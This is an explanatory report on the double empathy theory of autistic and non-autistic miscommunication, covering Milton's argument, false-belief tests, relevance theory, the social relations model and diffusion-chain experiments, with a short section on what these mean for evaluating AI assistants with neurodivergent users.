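# Double empathy and the evaluation of AI assistants: is misunderstanding with neurodivergent users a two-sided failure?

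## The double empathy problem and the view it opposes

The double empathy problem is the claim that autistic and non-autistic people have difficulty communicating with each other because each group has trouble understanding the other. The British sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, named the idea. It opposes an older view, which the diagnostic criteria for autism still reflect, that autistic people have an impairment in social communication.

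An ordinary exchange at work shows where the two views differ. A supervisor explains a procedure to a new autistic employee, who asks, "Why?" The employee wants the reason because the steps make little sense without it. The supervisor takes the question as a newcomer's challenge to someone with far more experience, and snaps. An autistic writer describes such scenes in *Your autistic employees need to be allowed to ask clarifying questions*, from Specialisterne, which helps autistic people into work. NeuroClastic's *Why do autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other so often?* puts "Why?" first in its list of twelve common misunderstandings. Both are personal testimony and don't show how often this happens.

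The supervisor's mistake is understandable. According to NeuroClastic, non-autistic people can use "why?" either to ask for information or to imply that an idea is ridiculous. A listener who knows both uses has to guess which one is meant. The employee did not foresee how the word would sound and the supervisor misunderstood it, but an assessment of the employee's social skills would record only the employee's mistake.

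A neurotype is a broad pattern of thinking, sensing and communicating. Neurotypical people have a neurotype that fits what their society treats as normal, while neurodivergent people, such as those with autism, ADHD or dyslexia, have one that departs from that norm. Milton wrote about autism, but Reed and Vogus (2026), in *All the workplace is a stage*, extend his idea to neurodivergent workers in general. They expect interactions between people with different kinds of neurodivergence to go much like those between autistic and non-autistic people, though they add that this needs testing. The evidence covers a narrower group than the theory does. As *Communication in Autistic Adults* points out, the vast majority of autism research uses samples without significant cognitive disability, so even "autistic people" is often too broad a description of the people studied.

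### The deficit account

According to the deficit account, social difficulty in autism comes from an impairment within the autistic person. In the best-known version, the impairment is in theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people know, want, feel or believe.

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) began *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* by noting that low intelligence could not explain autistic children's social difficulties, since some of these children had ordinary IQs, while children with Down's syndrome were socially competent for their mental age. They suggested that autistic children might lack some particular ability, whatever their IQ.

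To find out, the researchers put on a puppet play. A doll named Sally put a marble in her basket and left, and another doll, Anne, moved it to her own box. When Sally came back, the experimenter asked the child where Sally would look for the marble. A child who understands that Sally now has a false belief points to the basket. The experimenter also asked where the marble really was and where it had been at the start, to check that the child had followed the story. He then repeated the play with his own pocket as the new hiding place.

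Of 27 typically developing children, who averaged about four and a half years old, 23 passed both times. Of 14 children with Down's syndrome, 12 passed both times. The 20 autistic children averaged nearly twelve and had higher mental ages than the children with Down's syndrome, yet 16 of them failed both times by pointing to where the marble really was. Every child answered the checking questions correctly, so forgetting or random pointing is a poor explanation for the failures. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children had a "specific deficit", largely independent of general intelligence.

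By the end of the 1990s researchers had about twenty such tests, most of which gave similar results, and Baron-Cohen had popularised the term "mind-blindness" for the supposed condition.

The puppet play separated theory of mind from general intelligence well, but it did not fully explain autism. Baron-Cohen and colleagues themselves noticed that four of the autistic children passed, though by diagnosis those four had social difficulties too. Later work found further problems with the explanation. *Mutual (Mis)understanding* (Williams, Wharton and Jagoe, 2021) cites a study by Peterson and Wellman in which autistic children acquired the parts of theory of mind in an unusual order, coming to understand that people can hide their feelings at the stage when other children come to understand false beliefs. Non-autistic adults also sometimes get theory-of-mind tasks wrong. Large studies, some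 of them by Baron-Cohen, have since found lower average scores among autistic people, but with roughly half of them in the unimpaired range on some measures.

A simpler limitation is that the study only tested whether the children could predict what a doll would do. Because nobody had to predict what an autistic child would do, an experiment like this can detect a deficit in the autistic participants but not other people's difficulty understanding them.

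### Milton's argument

Autistic activists had made this complaint for years. Jim Sinclair told an autism conference in Toronto in 1993 that communicating with autistic people meant having to "give up your assumptions about shared meanings". Gemma Williams quotes the speech in Medical Xpress' *How autistic and non-autistic people can understand each other better* (2024). Milton first used the phrase "double empathy problem" in a parents' group to explain that communication runs both ways, according to *Double Empathy On Stage* (2026), a Thinking Person's Guide to Autism report on one of his lectures.

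*On the Ontological Status of Autism* (Milton, 2012), a five-page article in *Disability & Society*, defined the problem as "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors", which grows as their ways of perceiving the "lifeworld" diverge. The definition takes this term and "natural attitude" from phenomenology. The lifeworld is the everyday world as a person lives in it, and the natural attitude is the unreflective assumption that the world is as it seems and that other people find it so too. When an autistic and a neurotypical person fail to connect, the neurotypical person feels an unusual breach in that attitude, while for the autistic person the failure is "an everyday and often traumatic experience". *The social self* quotes a later, plainer definition, which calls the problem "a breakdown in mutual understanding" that can happen between any two people and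 is more likely when their dispositions differ greatly.

The definition rests on an argument about what social understanding is. Cognitive psychologists, Milton wrote, tend to assume that a situation comes with a set of norms and a subtext, which a person either reads or fails to read. The puppet play fits this assumption, since the marble is in one place, Sally believes it is in another, and there is a right answer. In Milton's view, conversation has no such answer in advance, because people construct the subtext together as they go along. A breakdown in understanding therefore also happens between them, and it is a "double problem" because both people experience it.

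That last step, from a shared experience of misunderstanding to a shared cause, needs a further claim, that neurotypical people are themselves bad at reading autistic people. When a man who is hard of hearing mishears his wife, both of them experience the misunderstanding, but its source is still his hearing. Milton does make the further claim. He wrote that neurotypical "empathy" towards an autistic person is "often wildly inaccurate", and that the autistic person often finds it invasive, above all when the empathiser ignores protests that the guess is wrong. But his paper has no data on this. Experiments came later, and researchers still dispute whether the claim is precise enough to test. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism reports that Milton answered his critics by saying that the idea came from sociological theory, not psychological science, and that it does need refining.

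Milton's point about majorities needs less experimental support. Autistic people have to learn a good deal about neurotypical people to get by among them, but Milton observed that neurotypical people have no comparable reason to understand autistic people unless one is a close relative. He suggested that many autistic people have therefore gained more insight into neurotypical society than neurotypical people have into the minds of autistic people. The majority can also use labels. Someone who attributes the problem to the other person's condition no longer has to ask about their own part in it, and for them "the breach is healed perceptually", though the labelled person gets no such relief. Reed and Vogus describe a small workplace example, in which colleagues find a neurodivergent coworker's short answer "too blunt" when they could as easily have found it direct or efficient.

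Milton accepted that differences in neurology may well produce differences in sociality, so his account does not make autism a social invention. He also accepted that autistic people often lack insight into neurotypical perceptions and culture. He objected to calling the difference a deficit by comparison with an idealised picture of neurotypical life. A later statement of the theory, which Reed and Vogus quote, expressly denies that any two autistic people will connect automatically, any more than two random non-autistic people would.

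### How two competent speakers misread each other

In his paper, Milton says little about how a particular sentence comes to be misunderstood. Williams and colleagues supply a mechanism from linguistics, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory.

The theory starts from the fact that words leave much of a speaker's meaning open. In an example from Medical Xpress, someone who says "it's getting a bit chilly" may be cold, want to borrow a jumper, be asking to shut the window, or think it is time to go home. Listeners cannot weigh every possibility, so they look for the interpretation from which they learn the most for the least mental effort. In the theory, "relevance" means this balance of effect against effort. Speakers rely on listeners to do this and choose their words accordingly.

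For the search to reach the intended meaning, the two people need to draw on the same assumptions. Sperber and Wilson call a fact or assumption "manifest" to a person when their surroundings and mental abilities make it available to them at that moment. It is "mutually manifest" when two people share it and it is apparent to both that they do. Williams and colleagues propose that understanding breaks down when one or both people wrongly assume that something is mutually manifest.

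The exchange over "Why?" fits this theory well. The employee finds the reason for the procedure more useful than anything else they could be told, so they think the literal question is obviously worth asking and assume the supervisor sees that too. The supervisor thinks the reason is either obvious or irrelevant, which would make the literal question hardly worth asking, so they look for a more significant meaning and hear a challenge to authority. Both reason competently in the same way, but they start from different assumptions about what is worth saying. An autistic participant in *Social Skills Through an Autistic Lens* complained that neurotypical people "seek out hidden meanings in our words", as the theory predicts listeners will do when the literal meaning seems too trivial.

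Williams and colleagues attribute the different starting points of autistic and non-autistic people to differences in sensory experience and attention. They draw on monotropism, a theory by three autistic scholars, which holds that autistic people concentrate intensely on a few interests at a time, so things outside their current focus stand out less to them. This is plausible, but their own recordings give it only modest support. They asked eight autistic adults to talk about loneliness for roughly ten minutes with each of three partners: someone they knew, a non-autistic stranger and an autistic stranger. They planned to analyse breakdowns in the conversations, but 240 minutes of talk contained very few, whether the pairs were matched (the same neurotype) or mixed (different neurotypes). They instead analysed how smoothly the conversations flowed. A friendly chat at an autism charity, with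 no boss and no task, may be a poor place to look for misunderstanding. Still, relevance theory explains how two people can come to misread each other, though not how common this is.

### Common ground and repair

People often misread each other and usually correct the mistake within seconds. The psychologist Herbert Clark spent much of his career studying how they do this. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) define common ground as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that both parties to a conversation take to be shared. Saying something does not automatically add it to the common ground. In one of their recorded examples, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?", and answers no only after he says "yeah". Clark and Brennan argue that he had not succeeded in asking her the question until she had checked the end of his sentence.

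Her check and his confirmation are a repair, the turns in which people notice and correct a misunderstanding. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes partners who repair, expand or replace a phrase until both accept it. They stop when they believe they have understood each other well enough for their purpose, and they try to keep their joint effort low.

Seen this way, the employee's "Why?" is an attempt at repair. The writer in Specialisterne estimates that they take in about a quarter of a set of spoken instructions at first hearing, half after one round of questions and three-quarters after the next. A supervisor who takes the questions as insolence and cuts them off leaves the employee with only a quarter or half of the instructions. The supervisor also has no cue to start a repair. According to Clark and Brennan, people take a fitting next turn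 as evidence of understanding, and a rebuke seems a fitting reply to a supervisor who heard "Why?" as a challenge. The employee can tell that something has gone wrong, but the obvious remedy is another question. The writer recalls puzzling so much over why they had been snapped at that they took in no more of the instructions.

Inviting questions does not solve this by itself. Heasman (2017), in *Employers may discriminate against autism without realising*, describes an autistic trainee who often misunderstood what people said in meetings. His employers were willing to stop a meeting whenever he wanted something clarified. But he might not discover a misunderstanding until much later, when it had already caused a problem, and even if he noticed at once, he would have to find a gap in the talk, signal that he wanted to speak and have the confidence to do it. The employers believed that communication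 was good, but they were judging it by a neurotypical standard. Autistic adults in *Dropping the mask* also described asking for clarification, and stressed that it depends on the other person being willing to explain.

In one of the conversations recorded by Williams and colleagues, an autistic man and his non-autistic wife kept stopping to ask whether they had understood each other, perhaps because years together had taught them not to assume it. They still had trouble with the word "loneliness". He said he did not know what it felt like, and when she described a time she had felt it, he told her she was describing something else.

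### From people to AI assistants

An AI assistant is a chatbot that answers typed or spoken requests using a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. An evaluation of an assistant is a set of test requests or conversations with a rule for scoring the replies. Human testers can hold the conversations and score the replies themselves, but developers also use language models for both tasks. A simulated user is a model instructed to play the person in the conversation, and a model judge is a model that grades another model's replies.

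The exchange over "Why?" can easily happen with an AI assistant. Suppose an assistant recommends a way of organising a spreadsheet and an autistic user replies "Why?" The assistant might treat this as an objection, apologise and recommend something different, when the user only wanted the reason. An evaluator could mark the reply down or blame the user for a vague request. Milton's idea adds the possibility that the problem lies in the combination, and that either would have managed well with a different partner. The comparison with two people may be imperfect, since a language model has no lifeworld in any obvious sense.

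People are already looking to AI for help with this kind of misunderstanding. *Understanding the workplace needs of autistic adults in Singapore*, a study meant to inform AI support, records workers' accounts of instructions that leave the important part unsaid. One worker said, "We cannot read below the iceberg." An assistant could spell out the missing part for such a worker, or it could write instructions with the same gaps. Testers who share the assumptions needed to fill those gaps are unlikely to notice them.

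## How to tell a two-sided failure from a one-sided one

To tell whether the trouble in the exchange over "Why?" lay with the employee, the supervisor or the two of them together, someone would have to watch each of them with other people. The failure is one-sided if the employee's questions irritate every supervisor, including autistic ones, or if the supervisor snaps at every newcomer who asks for a reason. It is two-sided if the employee and the supervisor each do better with other people than with each other.

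The social relations model is psychologists' standard tool for telling such cases apart. Kenny (2021) says he and Larry La Voie developed it in the late 1970s. In *The Social Relations Model*, Back and Kenny (2010) explain it with a group of friends in a club. If Debby does not choose Alan, she may be choosy in general, or Alan may be someone whom few women choose. Or the two may have poor chemistry, in which case Debby chooses other men and other women choose Alan. Researchers have used the model on juries, speed daters, dogs, mice and countries, so it does not depend on the parties being human.

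### The parts of a score

Suppose one person describes a route of 20 steps and another traces it on a map. The score, Y, is the number of steps the listener gets right. For speaker i and listener j, the model is:

Y(i,j) = average + effect of speaker i + effect of listener j + effect of the combination

The average is the mean score of all the pairs, and it depends largely on how hard the route is. The speaker effect is how far scores are above or below that average when this person describes the route, whoever is listening. The listener effect is the same measure for the person tracing the route, whoever is speaking. Each person has both effects, because someone can explain well and listen badly. The effect of the combination, which psychologists call the relationship effect, is what remains of the score after subtracting the other three terms.

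Say the average score is 12, Maya's listeners usually get 14, and Tom usually gets 11 whoever is speaking. Maya's speaker effect is then +2 and Tom's listener effect is −1, so Tom should get 13 when he listens to Maya. If he gets 8, the effect of the combination is −5, which neither Maya's usual results nor Tom's explain.

This calculation needs a good deal of data, because nobody can know what Maya's listeners usually score without seeing her with several of them. Kenny warns that the model cannot be used if each person belongs to only one pair. If two people only ever did the map task with each other, they could score 5 out of 20 for years and nobody could tell why. The 8 might also be bad luck, since any real score includes some chance error. Locke (2016) explains in *Social Relations Model* that separating a lasting peculiarity of a pair from chance takes more than one measurement of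 that pair.

The double empathy problem is a claim about groups, which makes it easier to test than a claim about a particular pair. Milton's idea requires the effect of the combination to be negative on average when one partner is autistic and the other is not. A study that found a lot of poor chemistry would not be enough to support this, because any two people can have poor chemistry. An experimenter can test the idea by randomly assigning people to matched and mixed pairs and comparing the averages, even if each person has only one partner. However, such an experiment cannot show whose fault it was when a particular pair did badly.

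### What the two accounts predict

If only separate abilities matter, the effect of the combination is zero everywhere. Write m for the average, s for the speaker effect of a typical member of a group and l for the listener effect, with A for autistic and N for non-autistic. The scores of the two kinds of matched pair then add up to

(m + sA + lA) + (m + sN + lN)

and those of the mixed pairs, with the autistic person speaking in one and listening in the other, add up to

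(m + sA + lN) + (m + sN + lA).

These are the same six terms in a different order, so the totals are equal. Mixed pairs should therefore score, on average, exactly halfway between autistic pairs and non-autistic pairs, however large the autistic partners' difficulties are. A failure is two-sided only if mixed pairs score lower than that. The shortfall is the mismatch effect, the loss beyond what the partners' separate abilities predict.

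The invented scores below show both patterns. In the deficit pattern, a pair loses three steps if the speaker is autistic and five if the listener is, regardless of the other person's neurotype. In the mismatch pattern, everyone is equally able, and a pair loses six steps if the two people have different neurotypes.

| Speaker and listener | Deficit pattern | Mismatch pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic speaker, non-autistic listener | 16 | 15 |
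| Autistic speaker, non-autistic listener | 13 | 9 |
| Non-autistic speaker, autistic listener | 11 | 9 |
| Autistic speaker, autistic listener | 8 | 15 |
| Average of the matched pairs | 12 | 15 |
| Average of the mixed pairs | 12 | 9 |
| Mismatch effect | 0 | 6 |

In the deficit column, the two kinds of mixed pair average 12, but neither scores exactly 12, so a study has to test mixed pairs in both directions. In the mismatch column, autistic and non-autistic people both average 12, whether as speakers or as listeners, so the speaker and listener effects are all zero. In the model, the whole difference comes from the combination of speaker and listener, which adds three steps to a matched pair's score and takes three from a mixed pair's.

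The first two rows alone would badly mislead a researcher. With non-autistic listeners, autistic speakers do three steps worse than non-autistic speakers in the deficit pattern and six steps worse in the mismatch pattern, so they look twice as impaired in the pattern where they have no deficit. An assessment in which a non-autistic clinician talks to autistic and non-autistic people in turn has the same weakness, because it never pairs two autistic people.

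Everyday life has the same weakness. Suppose 19 people in 20 are non-autistic and everyone meets partners at random. Under the mismatch pattern, an autistic speaker's listeners would average 9.3 steps and a non-autistic speaker's 14.7. This would look like a one-sided failure, with the autistic person misunderstood by one partner after another, simply because nearly all the partners are non-autistic. In the keynote reported by Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, Milton described an autistic ten-year-old's situation as "95% of people don't understand me". The child could be right about that without being the cause, but would have to meet more autistic people to find out whether that was so.

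### Why falling below halfway is not enough

The halfway rule assumes that the partners' abilities add up, but a pair may do only as well as its weaker member, because a good listener can't trace a step that the speaker left out. Suppose non-autistic people could manage 16 steps and autistic people 8. Non-autistic pairs would then score 16 and every other pair would score 8. The matched pairs would average 12 and the mixed pairs 8, giving a mismatch effect of 4 even though all of the difficulty lies in the autistic people.

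A stricter test is whether autistic pairs do better than mixed pairs. However the speaker's and listener's abilities combine, replacing a weak listener with a stronger one shouldn't lower the score. So if autistic speakers get their route across better to autistic listeners than to non-autistic ones, non-autistic people cannot simply be the better listeners. Comparing non-autistic pairs with mixed pairs is much less useful, because the one-sided and two-sided accounts both predict that non-autistic pairs will do better.

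A result can pass the stricter test even if autistic pairs do worse than non-autistic pairs. Suppose non-autistic pairs score 16, autistic pairs 12 and mixed pairs 10 in both directions. Autistic people do better with each other than with non-autistic people, so there is a mismatch, but they also do worse together than non-autistic people do, which a deficit could explain. The two accounts can both be partly right, although researchers on both sides sometimes write as though one must be entirely wrong.

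Accuracy scores can also miss a mismatch effect, because people repair misunderstandings. A mixed pair that checks every step might trace the route as accurately as a matched pair but take twice as long. The effect would then show up in the time taken or the number of questions asked. Evaluators therefore have to decide what counts as good performance before they can say that mixed pairs do worse.

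### Three claims that people run together

When people call a misunderstanding two-sided, they may mean that it has causes on both sides, that each party misreads the other, or that both are responsible for fixing it. Writers often shift from one of these meanings to another. For example, the later definition quoted in *The social self* first describes a breakdown in mutual understanding, then adds that it is "hence a problem for both parties to contend with", which sounds like an instruction to them.

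Two people can misread each other even when the cause lies with only one of them. In the deficit column of the table, non-autistic listeners get seven steps wrong with an autistic speaker and only four with a non-autistic one. Autistic listeners get nine wrong with a non-autistic speaker. Each party misreads the other, but all the extra errors come from the way the autistic partner explains or listens. Experiments showing that non-autistic people misread autistic people therefore support the double empathy problem less than they seem to. They do refute the claim that only autistic people misread others.

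A misunderstanding can also have causes on both sides when only one person misreads the other. The supervisor misheard "Why?" as a challenge, but the employee may have understood the supervisor's instructions as far as they went. The misreading could still come from the combination of the two people, if other listeners would have taken the question literally and the supervisor reads other newcomers correctly. The mismatch effect can't be used to tell whether misreading is mutual, because it averages over the two directions. Mixed scores of 9 and 9 give the same result as mixed scores of 3 and 15. Studies of mutual misreading therefore have to report the two directions separately.

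*Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem* describes the double empathy approach as treating both parties as "equally contributing to poor outcomes". The model gives no basis for "equally". An effect of the combination belongs to the pair and can't be divided between the partners, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height. Where the speaker and listener effects are not zero, the partners' contributions can be compared, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

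The equation does not include responsibility. The wife of the man who is hard of hearing can face him and speak more clearly, and most people would think she should, although the cause is his hearing. Two people may also be perfectly mismatched when only one of them can adapt. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism mentions research on misunderstandings within families, in which relatives blamed the autistic person while the autistic person considered both sides. This shows a difference in who accepts responsibility, but it doesn't establish what caused the misunderstandings.

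### Is the idea precise enough to test?

The arithmetic is simple, but the argument continues, partly because Milton never stated his idea in this form. Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, call work on it "a striking example of a weak derivation chain". A derivation chain is the series of steps that leads from a theory to evidence. Researchers define a concept, find a valid way to measure it, work out what the theory predicts about the measurements, and then test that prediction. If the concept is vague, every later step is less reliable.

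They consider the concept of empathy vague. In The Conversation, they define it as feeling the emotions other people feel, and complain that double empathy research confuses it with mentalising, another name for theory of mind. In their paper they call this the "jingle-jangle" fallacy, using one name for different things or different names for the same thing. They think that, as a result, many experiments said to be about double empathy do not measure empathy, while supporters cite others that never set out to test the theory. They also object that the field relies heavily on people's own reports of their experiences.

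In terms of the model, the complaint is that nobody has agreed on what Y is. This is a serious problem when combining evidence from different studies. A pair might trace a route perfectly and dislike each other, or enjoy a chat in which neither understood much. A study that finds a mismatch effect on liking therefore does not contradict one that finds no effect on accuracy, and neither tests "double empathy" in general. But the problem is less damaging to any single experiment. The map task has a clear measure of understanding, and its results would mean the same thing if Milton had chosen another name for the double empathy problem. People can understand what somebody means without sharing that person's feelings, and most of the misunderstandings in this report are failures to understand what somebody means.

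Livingston and colleagues' second criticism is more direct. They argue that the evidence does not support the theory's central claim, and write in The Conversation that being similar to someone "does not necessarily mean that you have more empathy for them". They are right to look for evidence here, because the stricter test is whether similarity helps. Even Reed and Vogus, who defend Milton's idea, call smoother communication in matched pairs a "core implication" of it. But "necessarily" is too strict a standard, because similarity can help on average even if many autistic pairs can't stand each other. Showing that autistic people have trouble understanding each other would not refute the theory either, because the theory allows for this as long as they have more trouble understanding non-autistic people.

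The same article points out that spending time with people unlike ourselves may increase our empathy for them, and that the theory does not predict this. But the theory doesn't rule it out. A mismatch that comes from unfamiliar assumptions should shrink as two people learn each other's assumptions, and Thinking Person's Guide to Autism reports the suggestion that some of the double empathy problem is cultural and can be lessened. Experiments on strangers and on old friends could therefore give different results.

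### The reply, and what it leaves untested

Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, accuse the critics of a double standard. An earlier review by Bollen found 31 different conceptions of empathy in autism research, so the well-recognised definitions that Livingston and colleagues expect Milton to use do not exist. Research on the deficit account also lacks agreed definitions. Its worse problem is that it often measures empathy by behaviour that neurotypical people associate with it, such as eye contact, and autistic people differ in this behaviour. Bollen and van Grunsven cite an analysis by Harrison and colleagues to argue that some well-known empathy questionnaires may be better at detecting autism than a lack of empathy.

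This part of the reply is convincing, and the model strengthens it, because both accounts make predictions about the same four kinds of pair and so need the same data. An experiment that never pairs two autistic people cannot favour the deficit account over the mismatch account, however carefully empathy is defined. But showing that a rival theory is also poorly supported does not supply the missing scores. *Interpersonal Adjustment as An Account for Communication Challenges*, a preprint that aims to build a framework for testing the mismatch account, says that the account has so far "lacked a formal operationalization", meaning a precise statement of what to measure.

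Bollen and van Grunsven doubt that a theory of empathy needs quantitative evidence. They suggest that empathy may be too complex and too sensitive to reduce to numbers, and they give weight to testimony, such as Jim Sinclair's description of exchanges between autistic people that "flow freely and easily". Consistent with this view, they leave out even quantitative studies that would support their case against the deficit account. Researchers can learn from testimony what a breakdown is like, and the employee who asked "Why?" knows things about that conversation that a score would not capture. However, Bollen and van Grunsven also say that a key hypothesis of the theory is that breakdowns "occur less frequently" between autistic people. To test this and measure the difference, researchers have to choose a comparison group and count breakdowns.

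They also argue that if both accounts are equally shaky, ethics should decide between them. The deficit account has encouraged people to see autistic people as less than fully human, and has helped justify intensive therapies meant to correct their behaviour. Livingston and colleagues also have an ethical worry, that clinicians are applying double empathy theory before anyone has shown it to be sound. In The Conversation, they object to claims that healthcare professionals are generally unable to understand patients with social difficulties. These ethical concerns are good reasons to be careful about what a teacher or doctor assumes while the evidence is poor, but they don't affect how well two people trace a route.

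The most awkward part of the reply concerns autistic pairs who do badly. Bollen and van Grunsven write that such results "do not necessarily contradict" the theory, because autistic people grow up surrounded by neurotypical norms. Many learn to mask (hide autistic behaviour and imitate neurotypical behaviour), and they may keep masking with one another. Reed and Vogus give an example from Reed's work. She and an autistic colleague met to find out why the figures on a shared dashboard were wrong. Reed had learned to open meetings with friendly small talk. Her colleague gave one-word answers and went straight to the data, perhaps because he was under pressure and afraid of saying something wrong. Both seem to have thought the other was rude, although Reed and Vogus say that his side of the story is their interpretation.

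Masking could well have this effect. It might also help mixed pairs, by making the autistic partner's behaviour more familiar to the non-autistic partner, which would shrink the mismatch effect further. But if good scores from autistic pairs support the theory and bad scores only show how much they were masking, no score can count against the theory. Researchers can test the masking explanation by measuring masking separately, or by changing how much of it people need to do. If the explanation is right, autistic pairs should improve relative to mixed pairs when neurotypical expectations are weaker.

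Reed and Vogus propose an experiment like this, in which researchers would vary the norms of a workplace or a conversation. They accept that if autistic pairs still misunderstand each other when the pressure to appear neurotypical eases, researchers should look elsewhere for the main cause, perhaps to general anxiety or differences in sensory needs.

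## Passing information between autistic and non-autistic people

The map scores in the previous section are fictitious. To get real scores, researchers have mostly used the diffusion chain, which works like the party game Telephone. An experimenter tells a story to one person, who retells it to a second, who retells it to a third, and so on. The researchers count how many original details remain after each retelling. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett used the method in 1932 to study how stories change as people pass them on.

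The method suits the halfway rule. When everyone in a chain is autistic, or nobody is, each retelling is between a matched pair. When autistic and non-autistic people alternate, each retelling is between a mixed pair, and the autistic person listens at one step and tells at the next. The average for a mixed chain therefore covers retellings from autistic to non-autistic people and the reverse.

### Nine chains in Edinburgh

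*Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (Crompton, Ropar and colleagues, 2020) reported on nine chains of eight adults at the University of Edinburgh. Three chains were autistic, three were non-autistic, and three alternated between autistic and non-autistic people, starting with a non-autistic person. The 72 volunteers had an average IQ of about 115, and the three groups were similar in age, gender and education. Everyone knew which kind of chain they were in.

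The story followed a bear through a surreal adventure and contained 30 scored details. The researchers wanted it to be unpredictable so that people could not easily fill gaps by guessing, and they left out social content. Each person's score was the number of details they passed on to the next person. The eighth and last person recounted the story alone.

Averaged over all eight positions, people in non-autistic chains passed on 12.40 details, people in autistic chains 12.96, and people in mixed chains 8.92. The average for the matched chains is 12.68, so the mismatch effect is about 3.8 details, or 30 per cent of the matched average. The result also meets the stricter test, because autistic people did better with each other than with non-autistic people. Autistic and non-autistic chains hardly differed, so there was no sign of a deficit, and the results fit a mismatch pattern unusually closely.

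### Where the mixed chains lost the story

Crompton and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the scores in each kind of chain. For non-autistic chains the line is

details = 22.10 − 2.15 × position

where position runs from 1 for the first teller to 8 for the last. For mixed chains the regression lowers the first number by 6.04 and adds 0.57 to the slope, which gives

details = 16.06 − 1.58 × position.

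The table shows what the lines predict at each end of the chain.

| Chain | First teller | Eighth teller | Details lost per retelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic | 20.0 | 4.9 | 2.15 |
| Autistic | 20.2 | 5.8 | 2.06 |
| Mixed | 14.5 | 3.4 | 1.58 |

Mixed chains started well behind the non-autistic chains but then lost details more slowly, so the gap shrank from about 5.5 details to 1.5. Crompton and colleagues instead write that recall in the mixed chains deteriorated "significantly faster", and cite the +0.57 as evidence. But scores fall along a chain, so adding a positive number to the slope makes the fall gentler. A missing minus sign doesn't explain the discrepancy, because with −0.57 the eighth person in a mixed chain would pass on about minus six details.

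Mixed pairs had less of the story left to lose, so their slower loss doesn't show that they were better at retelling it. *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions*, a later analysis of videos from the same experiment, leaves out the last pair in every chain. So little of the story remained by then that these pairs talked for only 50 seconds on average.

The low start is harder to explain. The first teller in every mixed chain was a non-autistic person who had heard the story from a researcher, and their score counts what they then told an autistic listener. No autistic person had retold the story yet, so the low score cannot come from an autistic person explaining it poorly, and it can hardly come from one misunderstanding it. Crompton and colleagues suggest that the first tellers may have felt anxious about talking to an autistic person, or may have deliberately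 simplified the story to help.

Either would be an effect of the combination, though an odd one, in which the listener gets less of the story because the speaker expects them to need less. As the researchers point out, it would matter in everyday life if non-autistic people routinely told autistic people less of what they know. But three people with poor memories may also have happened to go first. No autistic person started a mixed chain, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

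To allow for the low start, the researchers rescored everyone as a percentage of what the first person in their chain had passed on. Mixed chains still averaged lowest, at 52 per cent, against 59 for non-autistic chains and 64 for autistic ones, so the first tellers do not account for the whole difference. On this measure, though, the regression showed no clear difference in how fast the three kinds of chain lost details. Every chain begins at 100 per cent by definition, so a lower average without a steeper decline suggests that the mixed chains lost their extra details early on. If extra details were lost every time the story passed between an autistic and a non-autistic person, the gap should have kept widening, at least until few details were left.

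The main tests also treated the 72 participants as independent observations, but each person could pass on only the details they heard, so one poor teller early in a chain could lower the scores of everyone after them. In effect, the experiment compared three groups of three chains. The same team later reanalysed the scores by chain and found larger effect sizes, so the difference does not depend on treating participants as independent. Still, with only three mixed chains, two bad starts could account for much of the difference.

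### Fifty-four chains at three universities

Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*. The study was a registered report, which means that *Nature Human Behaviour* accepted the plan before anyone knew the results. The researchers therefore could not change their predictions afterwards without disclosing it, and the journal could not reject the paper because the results were disappointing.

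This time 311 adults, 154 of them autistic, formed 54 chains in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. Most chains had six people. Each chain passed on a new surreal story and a factual passage about an obscure piece of science, both with 30 details. Half of the mixed chains began with an autistic person. The researchers estimated that this many chains gave them a better than 95 per cent chance of detecting effects a third smaller than those found in 2020.

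The researchers predicted that mixed chains would pass on fewer details overall and lose them faster. They based the second prediction on their description of the earlier regression, which they repeated in the new paper, but the 2020 data had not shown faster loss. The first prediction matched the earlier result but failed in the new study, where autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains did not differ significantly on either passage.

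A study can fail to find a significant difference because it was too small, so Crompton and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data. The story scores were 7.91 times as probable under a model that excluded the type of chain as under one that included it, which is moderate evidence that the type of chain made no difference. For the factual passage, the scores were 125 times as probable under the model that excluded it, which is very strong evidence.

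These results fit neither of the invented patterns in the previous section. All three kinds of chain did about equally well, so there was no sign of an autistic deficit on this task. Crompton and colleagues stress this finding, and they are right that it is awkward for diagnostic criteria that describe lifelong impairments in social communication. But there was also no sign of a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people, which they had predicted they would find.

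In one exception to the overall pattern, autistic chains lost details of the story faster than non-autistic chains, by about three extra details between the first teller and the sixth. This did not happen with the factual passage. Nobody had predicted the difference, and it was barely statistically significant (P = 0.042). A study that tests this many effects is likely to produce one such result by chance, and the Bayes factor for the story favours a model without chain type. The result is worth checking in another sample, but it is too weak to support a claim of an autistic deficit.

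The researchers also told two-thirds of the participants which kind of chain they were in. They call the effect on scores "negligible", which is a little too strong. The Bayes factors for the model without this variable were 0.85 and 0.41, and values below 1 slightly favor the model that includes it. The experiment therefore didn't settle whether knowing a partner's diagnosis changes how much information people pass on.

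### Why the second answer differs from the first

*Communication between autistic and non autistic people* (Salvesen Mindroom Research Centre, 2024), the Edinburgh team's summary for the general public, attributes the changed result to a sample more diverse in age, nationality and gender. The journal article gives the same explanation and adds ethnicity and IQ. If two people differ in many ways, the other differences might obscure the effect of a difference in neurotype.

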